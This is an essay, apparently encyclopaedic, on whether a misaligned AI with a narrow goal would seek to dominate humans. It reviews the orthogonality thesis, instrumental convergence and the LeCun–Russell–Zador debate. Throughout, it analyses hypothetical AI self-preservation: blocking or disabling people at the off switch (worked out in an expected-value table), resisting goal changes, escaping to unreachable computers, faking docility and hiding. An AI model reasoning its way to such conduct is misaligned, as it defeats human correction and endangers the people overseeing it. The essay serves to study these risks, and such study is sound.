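# Would a misaligned AI with a narrow goal need to dominate humans?

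## Hostility, dominance, escape from control and disregard

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. This can result from ordinary mistakes. Engineers may give the AI the wrong instruction, or give it the right one but leave out conditions that any human employee would take for granted. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI asks what such a system would do to people. Researchers mostly discuss a very capable AI with a trivial goal and no feelings about humans, rather than the kind familiar from films, which hates humans or wants to rule them. They disagree about whether an AI with a trivial goal would need to overpower anyone.

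### Goals, means and intelligence

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the example of plane tickets. Almost everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and none of them needed an urge to buy tickets. A machine could similarly accumulate money, computers or influence without wanting them for their own sake. Humans are a poor guide here because evolution made us want some instrumentally useful things for their own sake. Arbital's example is curiosity. People enjoy finding things out, whereas a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would just work out whether learning a given fact was likely to lead to more paperclips.

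The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A machine could be very good at all of these and still devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculating the digits of pi forever. There are a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

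Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths, even if such truths exist and move anyone who fully grasps them. This is his answer to the obvious objection that a clever enough mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. His argument seems right, but it establishes only that a superb planner unmoved by moral truths is possible. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence (a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whichever goal its builders choose.

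The orthogonality thesis does not show that a machine with an odd goal would hurt anybody. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand might do nothing else. To argue that such machines are dangerous, Bostrom also needs instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Much of the dispute is about how far that claim holds.

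### One machine, four relations to humans

Suppose a firm builds a machine to run its paperclip plant. The managers want a steady, profitable supply of paperclips, but through some error the machine ends up with the final goal of making as many as possible.

Hostility means wanting humans harmed as an end in itself. A hostile machine would make fewer paperclips in order to hurt people. It would turn steel into weapons even if nobody stood in its way and the weapons never helped it make more paperclips. The goal of making paperclips doesn't require hostility, so the firm would have to add hatred as another final goal, by malice or by accident.

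Dominance is lasting power to decide what humans can do. The machine might buy up the steel industry, gain control over one or two governments, and put people to work in its mines on its own terms. It could want this power for its own sake, as some people do, or only because forced labour produces ore. If robots became cheaper than miners, only a machine that liked ruling would have a reason to continue.

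An AI escapes from control when it ends humans' ability to stop or change it, whether or not it also rules them. For example, the machine might copy itself onto computers that the firm cannot reach and make its paperclips beside an iron deposit in an empty desert. The managers could no longer switch it off, but they could still do everything else they could do before, and nobody would take orders from it. This is not dominance, though someone might reasonably find it alarming, since a machine that nobody can stop could do worse later.

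Disregard is conduct that harms humans as a side effect, because nothing in the goal counts against the harm. Suppose a firm's AI stays in its plant, under the firm's control, and drains a marsh to reach the ore beneath. A village downstream loses its fish and then its water. The off switch works throughout, and the AI neither hides its plans nor resists anyone, but the managers don't look at what it is doing until the marsh is gone.

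Behind disregard lies indifference, which is a fact about the goal: it gives no weight to what happens to humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a related definition in mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent score the state of each one, so that its total utility is a sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

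Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, that is, if Uᵢ(sᵢ) = Uᵢ(s′ᵢ) for every pair of states the region could be in. If humans live in region i, a thriving city there has the same utility for the agent as a crater. The agent acts there only to gain resources for use in other regions. A hostile agent's utility for the human region would instead rise as the people there fared worse. Indifference alone does not determine whether the agent will strip the region of resources or never visit it.

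These categories classify machines by motive, and the death toll may be the same in each. They do not separate deliberate from accidental harm. A machine that kills its managers so that they cannot switch it off acts deliberately, but this is a violent escape from control rather than hostility in the sense used here, since the machine would have spared them had they been unable to interfere. The categories can also overlap. Disregard on a large enough scale would end human control as a by-product, because it would kill the people who could switch the machine off. Bostrom covers both escape from control and disregard in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A machine has a reason to escape or get rid of people who might threaten it, and a reason to use people up as resources however harmless they are.

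A decisive advantage is enough power that humans could no longer resist or retaliate effectively. An AI with that advantage could presumably rule humans, but people tend to skip the question of whether ruling would serve its goal. In *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor quote a joke about this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Somebody notices that greater intelligence makes larger cheesecakes possible, and concludes that the age of superintelligence will be full of cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument leaves out why a superintelligence would want to make them. Likewise, anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will take over needs to explain why it would want to.

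### Two senses of "narrow"

A narrow goal concerns only one kind of thing, such as paperclips or a proof. In ordinary speech, "narrow" also suggests "modest", and people often confuse the two meanings, for example when they argue that a paperclip machine must be harmless because its goal concerns only paperclips.

A goal's modesty depends on whether it is bounded or open-ended. A bounded goal, such as making one cup of coffee, can be fully met. With an open-ended goal, more resources always help. The standard example is making as many paperclips as possible, which is a narrow goal that no number of paperclips would complete. Arbital has a purer case, a superintelligence whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Even if the button is already down, the machine would still have a use for a fortress around it and stores of energy to maintain it, because the goal has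 no end in time. Conversely, a broad goal can be bounded, like getting a hot meal to every household in a city this evening.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length essay on how to design a benevolent machine. Once an agent has fulfilled what he calls a "once-off" goal, no later event can undo it, so the agent's survival no longer serves that goal. He contrasts this with goals that need constant maintenance, or that an agent can fulfil more completely by maintaining them, which give the agent a continuing reason to survive.

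A bounded goal can still take a lot of resources. Finding a proof is a bounded goal, because the job is done once the machine has a correct one, but the search might take any amount of computing power. Bostrom doubts that even "make 32 paperclips" is as modest as it sounds. A machine that can never be perfectly certain of its count could keep checking it, and keep acquiring equipment to check it with, as long as the extra checks don't take away from anything else it cares about.

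### Where the examples come from

The machine that searches for a proof seems to be the oldest of the stock examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, citing a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, credit it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs faster. The attribution is a little uncertain, since *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky found such scenarios hard to take seriously because he expected people to test an AI a good deal before using it.

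In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky enlarged the disaster to the whole solar system, which the AI turns into computing hardware, "exterminating humanity along the way". He explained that a person who asks for a proof wants it for some further purpose, wants somebody to be there to read it, and does not want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If the builders make the proof the AI's only final goal, they leave out all of that context. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he complained that milder versions of the mistake were common among people who hoped to control AIs by giving them simple orders.

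The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper that lists Yudkowsky's essay in its references. Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The superintelligence ends up with making paperclips as its top goal, and starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopaedia-style entry by several authors, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little of the emotional charge of curing cancer or winning a war.

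The machine in Bostrom's 2003 paper does two of the things distinguished above. It uses up the planet, which is disregard. It would also resist with all its strength any attempt to change its goal, which is a step towards escape from control. Bostrom did not think that every superintelligence must resist in this way. In the preceding sentence, he finds nothing implausible in one whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt or to "liberate" itself.

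The best-known statement of the idea is in Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, drafted in 2006). He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. The first half of the sentence rules out both hostility and affection, and the second describes disregard. Neither half is about dominating people or escaping their control.

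Yudkowsky later combined the sentence with the paperclip example in a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published and answered. Yudkowsky argued that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips the machine could have made from you. Caplan is sceptical about the danger, but he readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Many people accept this but disagree about what follows from it.

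### Four positions

Some hold that machines have no drive to dominate, because that drive comes from human evolution rather than from intelligence. Others answer that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist control, since it cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. A third group argues that indifference is enough to cause catastrophe, because a powerful machine could take the resources humans live on without being hostile to them. Some expect a misaligned AI to trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them, either because it would benefit more from cooperation than from conflict or because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere.

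## The view that machines have no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the best-known case for this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short article for *Scientific American*. They argue that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence helps an agent pursue its goals but doesn't determine what they are. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so the two sides of this dispute start from much the same premise.

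LeCun and Zador also explain why people so easily confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans descend from often violent primates among whom intelligence was key to social rank, and rank helped an individual reproduce. Intelligence and the urge to dominate therefore evolved together in our ancestors, but intelligence doesn't produce that urge. An AI has no ancestors that had to survive and reproduce, so it didn't need to evolve a survival instinct. They conclude that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

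LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not see any link between intelligence and dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, so LeCun and Zador say that dominance-seeking correlates with testosterone more than with intelligence. A handful of species can't establish that correlation, but the main argument requires only one intelligent animal with no drive to dominate, such as the female orangutan.

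LeCun later put the conclusion more boldly in a social media post, writing that humans will still be the "apex species" when machines are more intelligent than they are. He pointed out that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, as The Decoder reported in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. He still held this view in 2026, in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika titled *Learning Abstractions*. He compared future AI systems to a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better scientists than we are, and said that "we will still be their boss". LeCun claims that designers can leave out the ambition that makes some human assistants want the boss's job.

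The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), which accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to certain testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. In the same essay collection, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argued in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015) that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being off.

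Pinker later joked that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer, namely women. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke with approval in an essay for Human Progress about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. But he adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. The footnote matters because an AI with no drive to dominate could still escape human control.

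### Whether AI could evolve the drive

LeCun and Zador assume that natural selection has not shaped AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is now doing so. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) set out his argument and try to rebut it.

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI development seems to meet all of them, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features that work. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish and power-hungry AIs.

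Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people often kill a dog that attacks humans, or at least stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the traits selected depend on who controls reproduction. Without anyone in control, selection favors whatever helps a creature survive and breed, whereas humans select for whatever they want. AI companies decide which systems to build, copy and release, and GPT-5 did not arise through GPT-4 competing with other models for survival.

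The paper notes that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select its AIs for lethality. The paper argues that the result depends on what the people doing the selecting want.

Hendrycks can reply that the breeders are not free to choose. Firms and governments in a race will adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and to seek power. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear energy became much safer despite commercial competition, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and even its engineers don't understand much of what goes on inside it. Plant breeders before modern genetics had a similar lack of understanding, and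 some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

The authors don't think that this opacity favours selfishness in particular. That seems right if selfishness means wanting survival or power for its own sake. But an AI with a narrow goal is still a worry. A firm that selects agents for getting jobs done may also select, without noticing, for habits that help them do so, which could include holding on to resources and working around people who interfere.

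A clever AI might also fake docility to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already need to be selfish to have a motive for this, so the suggestion doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it wouldn't help much against an AI that hid its aims for some other reason, and Boudry and Friederich say they are not ruling out such cases.

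They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry compares this to domestic animals going feral. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. Boudry welcomed their paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), but thinks the feral scenario is further off than they suggest. He does take it seriously, and says in the HAL essay that governments should probably ban self-replicating AIs.

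An AI with no evolutionary history may also pick up human drives from its training data. Today's language models learn from an enormous quantity of text written by humans, much of it about people who scheme for power or fight for their lives. Boudry doesn't believe that the models have such motives, but he grants that they can slip into role-play that is "functionally equivalent to deception". He thinks this is reason enough to keep them away from your email and your bank account.

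### Power as a means

Even if AI never evolves or imitates a drive to dominate, it might seek power because power is useful. Boudry and Friederich treat this possibility as outside the scope of their paper. Commenters raised it as soon as LeCun shared his article on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One of them, Elliot Olds, argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and seek power, because both would help it make money. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee.

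One of LeCun's answers was that instrumental aims are much weaker than hardwired ones. As evidence, he said that non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other. If power helps with nearly every goal, orangutans should be intelligent enough to seek it.

The orangutan is a weaker example for LeCun here. An animal that lives alone in the forest would gain very little by ruling other orangutans. LeCun's own article reports that males sometimes fight when dominance is useful, as when two want the same female. In a discussion of his "apex species" post, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a commenter observes that animals often dominate others to get mates or a larger share of the food. The orangutan example shows that an intelligent creature need not be born with an urge to rule, but it is little help in predicting what a much better planner would do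 if power were easy to get and useful to it.

Still, LeCun is partly right, because a purely instrumental aim matters only as much as it helps achieve the final goal. The paperclip machine, for example, has no use for miners once robots are cheaper. So the strength of a machine's interest in power depends on its goal and circumstances, and we can't determine it by looking at animals.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives a different answer, arguing that we use the word "goal" for two things. He contrasts the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across every situation and come with a sense of self, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of computer programs. A chess program tries to win, but it won't stop you from unplugging it one move before checkmate. In the HAL essay, he says builders should give all AI systems limited goals of this kind, which apply only while the system is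 running and are always subject to further instructions. They might even add a clause that sets the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

The chess program is a poor guide to more capable systems. It doesn't resist being unplugged because it evaluates only moves on the board and has no representation of itself as a program running on a computer. Boudry and Friederich point this out themselves and note that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. Limited goals are a more promising idea, but they are advice to builders, who could fail to instil a limited goal just as they could any other.

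### Safeguards, corrections and police

Most of LeCun's other answers in the debate are about what competent designers would do. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he argued, but nobody builds them. Pinker had made much the same point about table saws and space heaters, adding that AI was progressing so slowly that there would be plenty of time to learn from mistakes. Pinker also doubted that anyone would ever have a sustained economic motive to build a machine that matched the human mind. That doubt now looks wrong, since several of the world's richest companies are racing to build one.

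LeCun expected that designers who forgot a safeguard would add it later. Societies already correct children by teaching them and corporations by passing laws. He thought machines would be much easier to correct, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only give people reasons to behave. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that an AI's handlers could teach it how to behave without rewriting its code.

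His last resort was a second machine, built only to neutralise the rogue one. He claimed that it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The claim is reasonable for chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. It is much less obvious for a fight with a rogue AI. The rogue AI might hide, bribe someone or copy itself elsewhere, and a machine that could cope with all of that would not be very specialised.

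Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, added in his summary of the debate that machines built to fight rogue AIs might carry weapons and have misaligned goals of their own. LeCun replied that they would be like police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems only. That limit is also a safeguard, and someone would have to design it correctly.

LeCun has since developed the idea of safeguards into a design he calls "objective-driven AI". In August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun proposed systems that can only act to achieve the goals people give them, within hardwired guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over. He described them as the AI equivalent of instincts.

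In the 2019 article, AI is safe from one danger because it lacks certain instincts, whereas the later proposal relies on designers to build the right instincts in. The two claims are compatible, but the second is an engineering plan, and nobody yet knows whether it works. LeCun doesn't claim that present language models follow it. In a 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", and contrasted them with language models, which depend on fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour).

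Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, thought that there were too many conditions to write into an objective one by one, and that people would have strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough. Bengio suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He said that LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given the stakes. LeCun thought the discussion was premature until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for such a machine.

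### Facebook's objective

LeCun gave Facebook, his employer, as an example of how people correct a bad objective. He said the company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared.

Russell said that this supported his point: "Why did they stop doing it? Because it was the wrong objective function." Facebook's platform was not especially clever, but it was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun had insisted that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine the wrong objective, but a company full of able engineers had done so. Russell was glad that Facebook had reset the objective, but he assumed that the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, inside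 a corporation built to maximise profit.

The Facebook example is good evidence that competent people will deploy a bad objective at enormous scale, which makes LeCun's appeal to the good sense of designers look weak. People also noticed the mistake and corrected it, as he said they would. But the software that chose what Facebook users saw had no plans concerning the engineers who changed its objective, and it did nothing to stop them. Their success is therefore little evidence about whether people could correct a machine that foresaw the change and had a reason to prevent it.

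## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to resist control

Unlike Facebook's software, a more capable AI might make plans about the engineers who control it. Many people who worry about AI think it would have a reason to resist them whatever its goal was, because humans can switch it off or give it a different goal, and either would usually leave its present goal unfinished. This argument doesn't assume that the AI has a survival instinct or an urge to rule.

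### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument usually starts from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that first appeared online in 2007. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which he chose because it sounds harmless. He claimed that, unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. According to *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, an earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines, and Omohundro told them that chess machines could be dangerous too.

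Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He expects such systems to become increasingly like the rational agents of economics, which score every outcome with a utility function and choose the action with the highest expected score. An agent that falls short of this standard can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in a circle forever, buying a ticket each time, and never end up better off. Omohundro thinks that an AI able to rewrite its own code would look for weaknesses like this and remove them before anybody exploited them.

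Bostrom is less sure about this part, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone cunning enough to exploit it loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and saves some thinking. But the argument about the off switch doesn't require perfect rationality. The robot only has to recognize that it can't play chess while it is off. Adults at Omohundro's early lectures sometimes stood up, red in the face, to object. He later put the point in a single sentence, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

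*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to the chess example itself. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves that its designers gave it to search. More computing power would let the program search that space more deeply, but would never lead it to consider the plug in the wall. This is correct about chess programs. Omohundro's robot is different because it is assumed to be able to predict what its actions will do in the world, and the post also considers algorithms with a wider search space. So the drives depend on how much of the world a system takes into account when it plans, and skill at a game doesn't produce them.

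People can also control an AI by changing its goal. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that the chess robot would resist if someone tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This is a problem for LeCun, who expects engineers to correct a bad objective by editing it. The robot would judge the edit by the objective it already has, and so would see it as harmful.

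Omohundro doubts that engineers could solve the problem by restricting the machine. If they deny it access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they give it a kind of revulsion at changing itself, it may build another agent to do the computations it is averse to doing. He considers it hopeless to try to block every such workaround.

The robot would also want computing power to run its algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro says that a system will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Domination is only one of these methods, and the goal of playing chess doesn't favour any of them, so the robot would choose whichever gave it the most chess for the least trouble.

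Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He proposes building systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, much as human societies do with sociopaths. LeCun's safeguard terms and police machines are similar. They disagree mainly about how hard this is to do well. LeCun thinks only a fool would leave the safeguards out, while Omohundro thinks a chess robot built in the obvious way would lack them.

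### Bostrom's version

Bostrom stated the claim more carefully. In his version of instrumental convergence, many intelligent agents would pursue the same intermediate goals across a wide range of final goals and situations. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a craving that willpower has to hold down. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. An AI might likewise keep itself running only because doing so helped it achieve its goals, and it would stop trying once that was no longer true.

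Survival is useful to any agent whose goal extends into the future, because the agent can then keep working toward it. Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself and move between machines, so preserving a particular body or computer may matter little. An AI with a hundred copies might have little reason to stop someone from unplugging one of them, but it would have a reason to stop someone from retraining them all. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected a successor with the same goal might let people switch it off.

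There are exceptions, because an agent sometimes has reason to change its own goals. It might do so to win the trust of others, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting its partners check that it does. It might also discard part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with the idea that an agent could give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. Omohundro adds that a defeated military system would rather accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones than let the victor destroy it. Humans could therefore sometimes get an AI to accept correction by threatening something worse. The threat would have to be credible, so this would stop working once humans could no longer carry it out.

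Resources help with almost any goal, and some of their uses, such as the backup systems and perimeter defences Bostrom mentions, are directly relevant to control. He also thinks that an agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that the presence of other agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments compelling but mostly philosophical, so they set out to formalise them.

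Bostrom concludes that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal, if it could. The machine might still behave well for years if promoting human welfare happened to be the best way to get more digits. But if it later came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

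### Russell's coffee robot

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with a coffee-fetching robot whose best plan can be calculated. He described it as a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent collects rewards by choosing actions that lead to new states with known probabilities. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had not put in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

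Unlike the button in this example, real countermeasures have drawbacks for the robot. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that a person in the kitchen will switch the robot off on the way with probability 0.02. The robot can leave the person alone, block the switch, which lowers its payoff by 0.005, or disable the person, which lowers its payoff by 0.01. Assume for now that both measures always work.

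| Robot's choice | Chance of delivery | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Block the switch | 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Disable the person | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The robot blocks the switch. If it couldn't, it would disable the person, since 0.99 is still better than 0.98. In general, a measure that always works is better than doing nothing if it lowers the robot's expected payoff by less than the risk of a shutdown does. If both measures would lower it by more than 0.02, the robot does nothing and accepts the risk. Russell once told *Vanity Fair* that the robot would kill anyone who threatened it, because "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". That is true only if countering the risk lowers the expected payoff by less than the risk itself does.

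The goal gives the robot a reason to avoid interruption in whichever way takes the least effort. This need not involve power over anyone. The robot could lock the kitchen door, take another route, or tell the person that the coffee is nearly ready. Disabling the person was never the best choice in the table, and ruling the household would take far more effort than is needed to deliver one cup.

LeCun made a further point about the coffee robot, which was that its interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so you can then turn it off. He is right about a robot with one cup to deliver. The sum changes a good deal if the job goes on. Let the robot deliver one cup a day for a year, and let the person have a 0.02 chance each morning of switching it off for good before it sets out. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect to deliver only about 49 cups:

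0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98³⁶⁵ ≈ 49

With the switch blocked for the whole year, it delivers 365 cups. It would therefore give up as many as about 316 cups to block the switch, whereas the robot with a single delivery would give up no more than a fiftieth of a cup. Both have narrow goals, and the person is no more hostile to one than to the other. The robot with more deliveries would still block the switch rather than disable the person if that meant losing fewer cups, but with so much at stake, it could gain from measures that the other robot would never consider.

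### Zador's objection

Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author, questioned whether killing humans would be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. He argued that if the robot is not omnipotent, killing people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If it is omnipotent, it has endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He thought killing all humans would almost never be the best plan.

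The table supports him in the case of a single cup of coffee. Disabling the person gains the robot only 0.01 over leaving them alone, so a 1% chance that somebody retaliates and stops the delivery cancels the gain. With a 5% chance, the value of violence falls to 0.94, well below the value of doing nothing. Blocking the switch might also provoke people, but it remains better than leaving the switch alone until that risk reaches 1.5%.

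Russell replied that he had only made a claim about the toy problem as he defined it. He said Zador's answer was like denying that 2+2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is "also one of the things we are trying to avoid". This seems to me the most important reply in the exchange, because Zador's alternative to violence was a very secure escape from control. The household with the forcefield is safe from the robot only as long as the robot never does anything else that people need to stop.

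Zador also compared killing to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is a solution but hardly a natural one. He thought that people fix on killing because humans so often resort to it, and that it is neither common in nature nor very effective in the long run. He may be right about why the idea comes to mind so easily. But a planner ranks solutions by how well they serve its goal, not by how natural they are. Violence could therefore rank first even if there are many gentler alternatives, depending on how its drawbacks and risks compare with theirs.

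Russell and Zador were partly arguing about different things. Russell used a toy example, which could show only that resisting control can be the best plan even without a drive to dominate. Zador was talking about what would usually happen in the real world. Settling that would have required asking how likely it is that gaining power is the best way to achieve the goals an AI might plausibly have in the real world, or that training produces an AI that acts on such a plan. Theorems on power-seeking address a version of this question for idealised agents.

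Russell also argued that, even without knowing how a future system will work, we can see a problem with making it ever better at achieving a fixed objective. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective. His description was fair in 2019, but it fits today's AI agents much less well. Researchers have since tested whether such agents resist shutdown.

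### From escape to dominance

In Omohundro's 2013 account, the chess robot first tries to keep people from unplugging it. If it believes the roboticist will persist, it also adopts the aim of "permanently stopping the roboticist", and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

The coffee robot's choice can depend on how persistent the person is. Suppose the person will try to press the switch three times, and the robot loses 0.005 each time it blocks an attempt. Blocking all three leaves the robot with 0.985. Disabling the person once still leaves it with 0.99, so if nobody retaliates, the robot now prefers violence, even though its goal and its feelings about the person haven't changed.

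Stopping one person is not dominance, but it becomes a step towards dominance if other people will take that person's place. Suppose the paperclip machine has moved to an iron deposit in an empty desert, where its managers can no longer switch it off. It is secure if they give up on it. But they might bomb the mine, cut off its supplies, or regain access to its software. If the machine expects them to keep trying, it has a reason to want some control over who owns bombers and what its former managers may do. If it needs that control permanently, it needs dominance, even though it has no interest in ruling for its own sake.

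LeCun offered the reassurance that even the most intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. That vulnerability is a good reason for a weak machine to behave, but also a reason for it to become less vulnerable. Zador's threat of retaliation similarly makes attacking humans risky today, but it also makes the power to prevent retaliation valuable to an AI that expects to need it.

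An AI might avoid conflict with people by hiding. People won't retaliate against a copy of the AI that they don't know exists, so that copy needs no power over them. An AI with a decisive advantage could also leave people free, because nothing they did would matter to it. The reason to dominate people should therefore be strongest between these two cases, when the AI can control them without too much effort or risk and they can still do it serious harm. Nobody knows how long that stage would last.

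### The threat of a rival

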